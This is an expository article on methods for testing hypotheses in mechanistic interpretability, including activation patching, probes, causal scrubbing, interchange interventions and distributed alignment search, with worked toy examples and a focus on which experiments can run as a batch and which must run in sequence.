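# Generating and verifying hypotheses in mechanistic interpretability: which steps must be done in sequence

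## Background: mechanistic hypotheses, interventions, and batch versus sequential experiments

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Researchers can read every number inside a network and change any of them exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that nobody can do this with the weather, a brain or an economy. But a person can't understand an account in terms of millions of weights, so researchers look for a simple algorithm that the network really carries out. They must avoid what Geiger and colleagues call "just-so" stories, which have nothing to do with the network's inner workings.

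Researchers need experiments, often many, to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds plausible. They can plan some of these experiments all at once, but others make sense only after an earlier result is known. Where these dependencies arise determines how much of the work many people or machines could do in parallel.

### Networks as graphs

To reason about the inside of a network, researchers represent it as a computational graph, in which nodes perform computations and edges carry each node's output to the nodes that use it. Researchers choose what to treat as a node, such as a whole layer or a single neuron. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a node is often an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. A node's activation is the set of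 values it produces on a given input.

Every layer of a transformer adds its results to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention heads have added their part. The final stream is thus a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask about each of them separately.

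A circuit is a subgraph claimed to carry out a particular task. One well-known circuit continues repeated text. Given the tokens A B C A B, a two-layer transformer without MLPs uses two kinds of attention head to predict C. A previous-token head copies some information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also contains information about B. At the second B, an induction head in the later layer attends to the position of C because of this information, and makes C more likely to be predicted next.

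### Replacing an activation and watching the output

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network, overwrites one activation with a value from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation go on, and sees how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that deal with the landmark, the researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The model then runs on the Colosseum prompt, except that the saved output of one MLP takes the place of the fresh one. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every MLP. In symbols, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

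s(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced),

where M is a score for the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

The source of the replacement activation determines what the experiment measures. The Louvre prompt changes little besides the landmark, so activations from it show where the model represents the landmark. Activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the prompt's language. Overwriting an activation with zeros disturbs everything it carries. Resampling ablation uses the same component's activation on another input, which keeps the values within their usual range.

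Patching one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose a component C responds if either A or B does. Corrupting only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still activates C, so both seem unimportant even though the network needs at least one of them. Researchers have found such backup components in real language models. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching in the other direction, putting clean activations into a corrupted run, which reveals both A and B. This fails when C needs both A and B, but the original direction works in that case. In this small example, a researcher can run both directions without waiting for the result of either.

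### Why correlation is not enough

A less intrusive method looks for correlations without changing the activations. It usually uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later component uses. The probe may also be detecting a different property from the intended one. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy, but perhaps mainly by recognising the word.

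Such mismatches occur in practice, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations belonging to the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

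Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They took a probe for truthfulness and split the activations it reads into features, which are directions in the space of activations. Some features with large weights in the probe also strongly influenced the model's answer, according to a gradient-based estimate, but the probe's weights alone would not have identified them. Removing a set of these features flipped up to 27% of the model's True/False answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Over five repetitions, the averages for the first two groups were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%, but the order was the same each time.

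Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for suggesting hypotheses, which interventions must then test. But an intervention such as a successful patch shows that a component matters without showing what it computes. Finding the components that matter is called localisation, and it doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

### What a fully stated hypothesis contains

A typical hunch, such as "the middle layers keep track of the names", may be right, but no procedure can test it as it stands because it leaves open which activations to swap and what result would count against it.

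Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which introduced a method of testing hypotheses by resampling activations, defines a formal hypothesis as a triple, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) writes as (G, I, c). G is a computational graph of the network and must produce exactly the same results as the network on the chosen data. I is a smaller graph, the algorithm that supposedly explains the behaviour. The mapping c matches each node of I to a different node of G, and if two nodes of I share an edge, the matching nodes of G must too.

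In Redwood Research's toy example, a network takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D computes whether at least one check succeeded. It also holds that nothing else matters, including component C and the third number. Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers exceed 3, so if the hypothesis holds, replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other should preserve the behaviour. B's activations are not interchangeable here, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's activation can come from any input. Anyone can work out from the triple which swaps should be harmless, without asking the person who proposed it. The triple has to specify that A holds the result of the first check, but not how A encodes it.

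A parallel line of work treats both the network and the algorithm as causal graphs without loops, as *Parasite Features* (2026) does, and calls the mapping between them an alignment. Its standard experiment, the interchange intervention, makes the same swap in both graphs and compares the outputs. In both approaches, researchers must supply the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation because researchers had to work out which alignments to test, and if they chose the wrong ones, they might miss a causal structure that exists.

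### Three ways of ordering experiments

In a batch test, experimenters fix all the experiments, or the rule for drawing them, before seeing any results. For example, if one dead bulb has put out a string of sixteen Christmas lights, sixteen people could each test one bulb without knowing what the others found. Experiments in a batch can also be sampled at random, as long as no result changes the odds of drawing each one.

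One person with a meter could instead check whether current passes through the first eight bulbs. If it does, the dead bulb is among the other eight, and the next reading tests half of those. The person finds the bulb in four readings. Which bulbs to test next depends on the previous result, but the rule for choosing them can be written in advance, so this is a fixed-rule search.

Now suppose every bulb passes its test and the string stays dark. Somebody notices a flicker when a door slams, suspects a loose wire, and opens the plug, which wasn't on any of the cards. In an open-ended search like this, results may lead to hypotheses or experiments that nobody had listed at the start.

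A fixed-rule search takes four readings instead of sixteen. It can always be turned back into a batch by running every experiment the card might call for and consulting the results afterwards, which takes fifteen readings for the lights. In general, n yes-or-no steps can call for up to 2ⁿ − 1 different experiments, so the size of the batch can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An open-ended search can't be turned into a batch this way, because nobody could have listed the possible experiments in advance.

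Interpretability research has all three. Patching every MLP in turn is a batch. ACDC, the algorithm of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is a fixed-rule search. It works backwards from the output and tests one edge of the graph at a time. If removing the edge barely changes the output score, ACDC deletes it; otherwise, it goes on to the edges that feed it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-ended kind in its account of circuit research. Researchers guess from intuition what a component does, design a custom experiment, and revise the guess, usually several times. The paper adds that published work rarely shows this loop and presents only the final description.

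### What sequential dependence is not

Sequential dependence means that the choice of the next experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. The order in which a network computes does not create this dependence. Layer 5 cannot run before layer 4, but the researcher decides what to swap before either runs. Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which a value from one patched run becomes the replacement in another. These runs must happen in order, but a researcher can plan them all beforehand because no choice depends on seeing the intermediate value.

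Experiments can be independent of one another even when there are many of them. Patching each attention head separately in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads takes 144 patches, which 144 machines could run at the same time.

Needing a lot of compute is different from needing to run experiments in sequence, though the two are easy to confuse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) says exhaustive patching takes a lot of compute because each layer and position requires a full extra run of the model. Edge attribution patching needs only two forward runs and one backward run because it estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. It is less exact and uses far less compute, but it doesn't remove a sequential step, since the exhaustive runs could already be done as a batch. Causal scrubbing can also take a lot of compute because, according to *Towards Automated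 Circuit Discovery*, the number of paths it must follow through a branching graph grows exponentially. ACDC tests each edge quickly, but its tests must run in sequence because each result determines which graph to test next.

### The question and two candidate answers

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two modes of work. In exploratory mode, researchers run experiments to find circuits and generate hypotheses, and in confirmatory mode, they check a circuit they already have. This distinction does not exactly match the one between sequential and batch experiments, because exploration can involve both. Exploratory patching is often a sweep, which is a batch. But Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb is to patch coarsely first, then more finely, and finally along single connections. These steps are sequential because the coarse results show where to look closer.

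On one view, researchers need to see one result before choosing the next experiment only when generating hypotheses, because the verification experiments follow mechanically once the graph, the algorithm and the mapping are written down. Redwood Research presents this as a merit of its method. On the opposing view, verification also requires seeing one result before choosing the next experiment, because a single test is seldom enough. Sharkey and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers go back after a failed validation to improve their description of the components, or even their way of dividing up the network.

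Part of the disagreement may come from the word "verification", which can refer to three tasks. Suppose someone claims that bulb seven in a string of lights is dead and the others work.

- **Scoring the hypothesis.** Put in a new bulb and see whether the string lights up. For a network, the score measures how well its behaviour survives the swaps that the hypothesis allows.
- **Finding out why it failed.** If the string stays dark, there may be a second dead bulb, or the replacement may be faulty. A low score for a network likewise leaves open whether the algorithm is wrong, the mapping points to the wrong component, or the hypothesis omits a component that matters.
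- **Ruling out rivals.** If the string lights up, the old bulb may still have been fine and merely loose in its socket. Putting it back would settle that, but only somebody who has thought of the loose socket will try it.

Rival hypotheses are a practical concern in the study of neural networks. Redwood Research acknowledges that its test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues list cases where different methods gave different interpretations of the same phenomenon. Whether steps must be done in sequence may depend on whether the task is generating hypotheses or verifying them.

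## Causal scrubbing: how one batch of tests scores a whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing gives a fully stated hypothesis a single score. Before Redwood Research published the method in 2022, researchers mostly designed new ablations for each claim, and anyone judging the result had to know both the claim and the network well. Redwood Research wanted something closer to automatic software testing, with tests that follow from the hypothesis. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still named causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour, along with interchange interventions.

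### What the test needs

The test needs a dataset with correct answers and a measure of behaviour, as well as the network graph G, the hypothesised algorithm I and the mapping c. The measure is usually the loss, which rises as the network's predictions get worse. The last node of each graph computes the loss, so the hypothesis explains why the network's average loss on these data is low. The hypothesised algorithm may make mistakes, but the network should then get the same inputs wrong.

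Researchers can redraw G to suit the claim, provided its results stay the same. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a fuller account of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes several common changes. Researchers may copy a component whose output serves two purposes, or merge several components that jointly compute one feature. They may also split a component's output into a part predictable from the input and a leftover error, then test whether the predictable part is enough.

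### Which activations the test replaces

If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of replacement should leave the average loss unchanged. A component included in the graph I can take its activation from any input that gives the same value at the matching node of I, and a component left out of I can take its activation from any input in the dataset. An interchange intervention, by contrast, may change the model's answer, because it makes the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm and compares the two answers.

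Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in every run. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each included component that feeds the current node, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the current input on that component's hypothesised value.
3. For the left-out components that feed the current node, draw one input at random from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
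4. Go to each included component, treat its newly drawn input as the current one, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until you reach the network's inputs.
5. Compute forwards again from the collected values and record the loss.

The scrubbed loss is the average over many rounds. In step 3, all the left-out components that feed the same node share one random input. Otherwise the score would depend on how the graph is drawn, for instance on whether it treats an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. Researchers can instead sample a separate random input for each component, but that tests a slightly stronger claim because it allows more swaps.

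### One round with actual numbers

In Redwood Research's toy example, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D combines the two checks with "or", and C plays no part. Each input also includes the correct answer, so the two earlier inputs in full are (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True).

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). The table follows one possible round, with further inputs made up for the purpose.

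| Component | Condition on the draw | Input drawn | Numbers the component receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4, True) | None directly; D reads A, B and C |
| A | First number exceeds 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2, True) | (9, 4, 8) |
| B | Second number is 3 or less, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 9, False) | (4, 1, 2) |
| C | None | (0, 9, 3, True) | (0, 9, 3) |

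Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number, so it receives only the 9 from its drawn input, and its other two numbers come from another random input. B likewise receives only the 1 from its drawn input.

The network receives none of the three reference numbers, but D should still output "true". B's check passed on the reference input and now fails. The hypothesis allows this because the draw for D replaced the inputs to A and B together, and (8, 0, 4) gives the same output at D as (5, 6, 7).

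Suppose somebody wrongly claims that only A matters. On the reference input (2, 6, 7, True), the intact network outputs "true" because of the 6. Under the wrong hypothesis, A's activation can come from any input whose first number is 3 or less, and B's can come from any input, such as (8, 0, 4). Both checks then fail, the network outputs "false", and the loss goes up.

### The score

The score places the scrubbed loss on a scale between two others:

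score = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact) × 100%.

L_intact is the loss of the unmodified network, and L_shuffled is its loss with the correct answers randomly shuffled among the inputs. A hypothesis that preserves the average loss scores 100%, and the empty hypothesis, that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, scores 0%.

Suppose each of the three numbers is a whole number from 0 to 9, every combination is equally likely, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. The intact toy network makes no errors, and shuffling the answers produces 26.9% errors. Scrubbing under the correct hypothesis produces no errors, so that hypothesis scores 100%. Scrubbing under the claim that only A matters produces 19.2% errors, so that claim scores (26.9 − 19.2) / 26.9, or 29%.

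Shuffled answers give a higher loss than a cautious guess that uses no information about the input. Chan and colleagues chose them anyway because they wanted to explain the network's guesses, including the confident ones. They add that the percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero, and that it means little as a fraction and is mainly a convenient way to compare losses.

A few months later, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, commented on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. For lower scores, he suggested checking whether the explanation helps with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

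A high score is also easier to get with a vague hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis could treat the whole toy network as one box that checks whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. This scores 100% too, but it doesn't explain what A and B do. Every added claim about the inside of the box allows more swaps, so a mistake is more likely to show up. In Redwood Research's own test on a network that classifies strings of parentheses, the score fell as the researchers added detail to their hypothesis.

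### Why this is a batch test

The algorithm makes its draws without running the network, though it looks sequential because it works backwards and each draw depends on the one before. In the example, B needed a second number of 3 or less only because the draw for D happened to be (8, 0, 4), and that draw was a random choice, not the result of an experiment.

The published pseudocode makes this easy to check. To find the inputs that agree on a value, the algorithm evaluates the nodes of I, the hypothesised algorithm, and never the nodes of the network. So a researcher could carry out the whole procedure in this order:

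1. Write down the hypothesis, the dataset and the number of rounds.
2. Evaluate I on every input, and group the inputs by the value they give at each node.
3. Draw the inputs for all rounds and print the complete list.
4. Run the network on every item on the list, on as many machines as are available.
5. Average the losses.

The rounds are independent, so the loss from one doesn't affect another. The recursion sets the order of the computation but doesn't determine which experiments are run.

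Chan and colleagues give an equivalent mathematical description. They copy parts of the graph until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, which turns the graph into a tree. If there are n copies of the input, one round draws n inputs from a fixed joint distribution and runs the tree on them once. They prove that this is the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution in which the values that feed each node of I occur together as often as they do on ordinary inputs. The method therefore gives each node a normal combination of hypothesised values and randomises everything else.

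Since the score comes from independent draws, ordinary statistics show how many rounds it takes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats tests of this kind as estimates of an average over a declared distribution of inputs and interventions. If every result lies between 0 and 1 and the number of draws n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within

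√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. At 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 takes 738 draws, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. For a loss without an upper limit, researchers have to cap it first.

Asiaee says researchers usually work sequentially and adaptively, watching the results come in, deciding when to stop, and looking for failures. The formula above doesn't cover someone who keeps checking and stops when the number looks good. For that case, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, ranges that hold simultaneously at every point in the run. In their simplest form, they are wider, with an error of about 0.11 instead of 0.05 after 738 draws.

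A version that adjusts to how much the results vary needs far fewer runs. In one of Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, it took 102 runs to establish that patching in a 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% of a behaviour, while the simpler version took 1,875. Watching the results can therefore save compute by showing when to stop, but it doesn't change which experiment comes next.

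The tests become sequential if researchers use observed failures to decide which swaps to draw next. Asiaee shows how to reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. Such steering proved more useful for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In one case, favouring the units with the largest outgoing weights raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131. That rule didn't depend on earlier results, so the case provides little evidence about result-driven steering. Computing the score requires neither kind of steering.

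### The cost of a batch

The computation in one round can grow exponentially, because the algorithm visits a component once for every path from that component to the output. If a component feeds two others, for example, the algorithm may draw a different input for each and then has to compute the component twice.

Suppose I has k layers of two nodes each, and every node feeds both nodes in the next layer. It then has 2ᵏ paths, which is 1,024 for ten layers and more than a million for twenty. Redwood Research's final hypothesis about the parenthesis network was far smaller, and testing it combined up to 51 different inputs in one round. Researchers can compute separate branches of the tree at the same time, so the growth mostly adds computation rather than waiting time. It still limits which hypotheses are practical to test.

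### Why the replacement comes from another input

Researchers could also test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average over the dataset, but Redwood Research argues that both test the wrong claim, that the network would work just as well with the component deleted. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no information the task needs. Taking the activation from a random other input tests this, because the component still produces its usual range of values, but they no longer depend on the current input.

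Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has three modules. It normally relies on M1 and M2, but M2 was sometimes switched off during training, and the model learned to use M3 in those cases. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks unimportant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input gives the model wrong information, and it performs noticeably worse.

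Replacing a component's output with its average can also mislead, because the component may never produce that value. Suppose the average output of an irrelevant component happens to push a model's numerical answers upwards. The replacement then improves performance if the model usually guesses too low on the chosen data and harms it if the model usually guesses too high, but neither effect shows that the component carries relevant information.

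The choice of replacement value has a large effect in practice. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the outcome of an ablation depends on it, and causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to read, but even these circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, a test that resampled only the parts outside the circuit was much harder to pass than one that replaced them with their averages.

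The paper uses averages anyway and answers Redwood Research's objections. It argues that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, in which case they should hurt performance much more often than help it. Unpredictable effects should mostly make a circuit look worse than it is. To guard against removing variation that the model needs, the researchers also removed the circuit itself and confirmed that performance collapsed.

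This defence is reasonable for circuits that score badly but weaker for those that score well. In the three-module example, removing M1 and M3 would hurt the model whether or not M2 matters, so the extra check could succeed and still miss M2. The paper says only that the check makes this problem less likely.

The source of the replacement matters too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a task in which the model must remember whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that shared a variable name, so patching within a pair left the name unchanged, and the test missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Causal scrubbing draws replacements from all the inputs the hypothesis allows, which helps avoid this problem if the dataset is varied. Researchers can choose the replacement before the first run, so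 the tests can still run as a batch whichever one they choose.

### What a single number leaves out

In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris asked whether a simpler method could have worked and guessed that it couldn't. He wrote that the method's main contribution is one number for the whole explanation, and that he didn't see how to get it without making every intervention at the same time.

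Separate tests are not enough because, like patching one component at a time, they can miss a backup. On the input (5, 6, 7), the toy network's A and B each look unimportant until a researcher replaces both at once. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing replaces activations both inside and outside the circuit. The method can therefore test claims about what the included components compute, as well as the claim that nothing else matters.

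But a researcher can't tell from a single score which claim failed. In the toy network, again with whole numbers from 0 to 9, a hypothesis that is correct except that it puts A's threshold at 6 instead of 3 produces 13.7% errors and scores 49%. A hypothesis that makes the same mistake about B instead also scores 49%.

That doesn't always require another round of experiments. Researchers who suspect the thresholds beforehand can score all 100 pairs, with A and B each ranging from 0 to 9, in a single batch. Only the correct pair scores 100%. Redwood Research did something similar on a small scale with the parenthesis network, scoring a basic claim alone, with each of two further claims, and with both. Each optional claim doubles the number of combinations, so the tests eventually need a lot of compute, but researchers can still plan them all in advance.

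They can't plan for a mistake that none of the listed alternatives corrects. Suppose the correct answer also depended on whether the third number exceeds 3, and C performed that check. None of the 100 hypotheses would score 100%, because all of them leave out C. The scores would show that something was wrong, but a person would have to think of C before testing it.

### Claims the test cannot check

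Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on the hypothesised value. This suits yes-or-no features but not continuous ones. If a component tracks the share of opening parentheses in a string, its activations at 50% and 51% should be nearly interchangeable, but the method never swaps them because the values differ. Redwood Research admits that requiring exact matches is inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that score imperfectly. Its researchers tried a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, which would also let an optimiser adjust hypotheses gradually, but they had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses into one.

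Sometimes no other input matches. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. The algorithm draws from all matching inputs, including the current one, so it can only replace this text with itself, and the claim passes without being tested. Researchers can avoid this if they can generate new inputs with the required property.

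The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose the first number in every toy input is either 1 or 8. The claims "A checks whether the first number exceeds 3" and "A checks whether the first number is even" divide the inputs into the same two groups, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score. If the features coincide in most inputs but not all, the wrong claim scores slightly lower but may still score well. A dataset in which the first number takes every value from 0 to 9 would distinguish the two claims, even if nobody had thought of evenness. In ordinary text, many features occur together, so researchers may have to suspect a particular alternative before they can construct inputs that separate it from their own hypothesis.

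## Interchange interventions: batch tests of an alignment, and alignments found by search

Interchange interventions, unlike causal scrubbing, include swaps that should change the network's output. In the method Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) present in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, researchers first write down an algorithm, then look for the places in the network that might hold its variables, and finally test each match with swaps. The swaps form a batch test, much as in causal scrubbing. Finding the right places is harder, and the best-known method is a search in which each step depends on the one before.

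### Two routes to the same result

The theory behind the method, causal abstraction, defines when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. Suppose a researcher can translate any state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The researcher could change something inside the network, let it finish, and translate the result. Alternatively, the researcher could translate the change, make it in the algorithm, and let the algorithm finish. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state this as an equation, which in slightly simpler notation is

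τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); τ(i)) for every input x and every intervention i.

N(x; i) is the state of the network on input x under intervention i, A is the same for the algorithm, and τ is the translation.

For each variable of the algorithm, the alignment specifies some places in the network and a function that turns their activations into the variable's value. Researchers know these functions for the inputs and outputs, but not for the steps in between. Interchange interventions don't require the unknown functions. To set a variable to 9, a researcher runs the network on an input for which the variable should be 9, and copies the resulting activations into a run on another input.

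### Testing a network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that correctly adds three whole numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some location L and then adds c.

The test uses a base input, which the network runs on, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source input, so swapping it into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The researcher then copies L's activation from the source run into the network's base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

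One match is weak evidence, because with these two inputs the network would also output 12 if L held b + c or a + c. Another source input, (9, 5, 4), distinguishes all the possibilities in the table.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (9, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 17 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 14 |
| b only | 9 | 9 |
| c only | 9 | 7 |
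| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the share on which the two outputs agree, the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(x; L ← x′) = A(x; S ← x′) ].

The sum runs over n pairs of a base input x and a source input x′. The arrow means L or S takes the value it has on x′, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

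The 1,000 possible inputs form 1,000,000 pairs. If L holds a + b and the network uses it as the hypothesis claims, the IIA is 100%. If L holds b + c, the outputs agree on only 6.7% of the pairs, including the one in the example. The baseline score depends on the task, though. When the answer is yes or no and both are equally common, a location unconnected to the variable can score 50%.

All million tests can run at once, because no result affects which pair comes next and the researcher, who knows the algorithm completely, can calculate every prediction before running the network. If the hypothesis has two intermediate variables and each takes its value from a different source, there are a billion combinations, so researchers test a random sample, which they can also draw in advance.

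### How the test differs from causal scrubbing

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the two methods in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They concluded that each accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects, although they did not write out a formal counterexample for every case.

Some of the disagreements arise because causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which swaps are allowed and never intervenes on it. For example, suppose a hypothesis says that every node stores everything it receives. No two different inputs agree on the stored values, so causal scrubbing can't swap anything and the hypothesis always passes, whereas interchange interventions reject it. One commenter on the post, from the causal-scrubbing side, replied that the restriction on swaps isn't fundamental and that nobody had yet written up a version without it.

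Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it makes separate copies for each path, a step known as treeification. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed D. If a researcher replaces B and C with activations from two source inputs, nothing from the base input reaches D, so D never combines more than two inputs. But three paths lead from A to D (A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D). With separate copies, each path can start from a different input, and a wrong hypothesis may fail only on such a three-way mixture. Treeification causes the exponential growth in computation described earlier, while one interchange run takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph.

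Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so an error that raises the loss on one input can cancel an error that lowers it on another. IIA avoids this by counting each pair separately.

Both methods compare only final outputs, whereas causal abstraction requires the intermediate values to match as well. If a network always gives the same answer, for example, any algorithm that ends in that answer passes, even if none of its intermediate steps occur in the network. With several intermediate variables, then, an IIA of 100% doesn't prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction in the full sense. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the weaker relation interchange abstraction.

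Early interchange tests also missed some wrong hypotheses because they changed only one variable at a time. Jenner et al. constructed a network that computes its answer five times and takes a majority vote. No single swap can change the vote, so a wrong hypothesis about the five copies passes. Later versions of the test fix this by swapping several variables at once. Researchers can choose which swaps to make and how to score them before the first run.

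### Where the alignment comes from

The addition example took the location L as given. In practice, someone has to find it, and Stanford AI Lab calls the number of candidates astronomically large. A variable might occupy one part of a layer's activations or several parts together. The researchers narrowed the choice with probes and attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to the output. In a small addition network, attribution might show that one hidden neuron contributes nothing, while a probe might suggest that another holds a + b. This screening has to finish before the swaps start, which adds a sequential step.

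Researchers can avoid the screening by testing every candidate on a list and keeping the best. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this for groups of neighbouring neurons, and testing 32 groups took 31 seconds. They estimated that testing every possible group of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Those tests could still run in parallel as a batch, so enough machines could finish them quickly. For groups of 32 out of the 768 values in a layer of BERT, an early Google language model, the estimate was 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, which is impractical with any number of machines.

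A longer list doesn't help if the variable isn't in any group of neurons. The same paper gives the example of a tiny network that should output "true" only if its two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden neurons compute 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The network is correct on all four input combinations.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron holds p, and the test uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's makes both inputs 1 in the algorithm, so it predicts "true". In the network, the first neuron changes to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The test fails because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. But if a researcher treats the two activations as a point on a plane and rotates the plane by 20 degrees, the new coordinates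 are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives the predicted answer every time.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduced, looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Fix the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
3. For a group of base and source inputs, rotate the activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
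4. Compare the outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation slightly so that they agree better.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 without changing the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the network checks each pair for equality separately and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best group of neurons on the list reached 60% (chance is 50%).

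DAS is a fixed-rule search. Each new rotation depends on how the previous one performed, but the rule for choosing it is set beforehand. With the paper's settings of 640,000 training pairs, groups of 6,400 and at most ten passes, the search makes up to 1,000 adjustments in sequence. This took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card and needed no human judgement. The searches for different layers, sizes and algorithms are independent and could run in parallel.

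| Procedure | What determines the next experiment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Test an alignment that a researcher has stated | A list of pairs written in advance | Batch test |
| Score every location on a list | The same list of pairs for each location | Batch test |
| Add neurons to a group one at a time | Which neuron helped most so far | Fixed-rule search |
| Learn a rotation with DAS | How well the last rotation performed | Fixed-rule search |
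| Test a learned rotation on new pairs | A list of pairs written in advance | Batch test |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the one-neuron-at-a-time search as its simplest way of finding an alignment. Researchers still have to supply the algorithm, because none of these procedures finds it.

### Why a learned alignment needs new pairs

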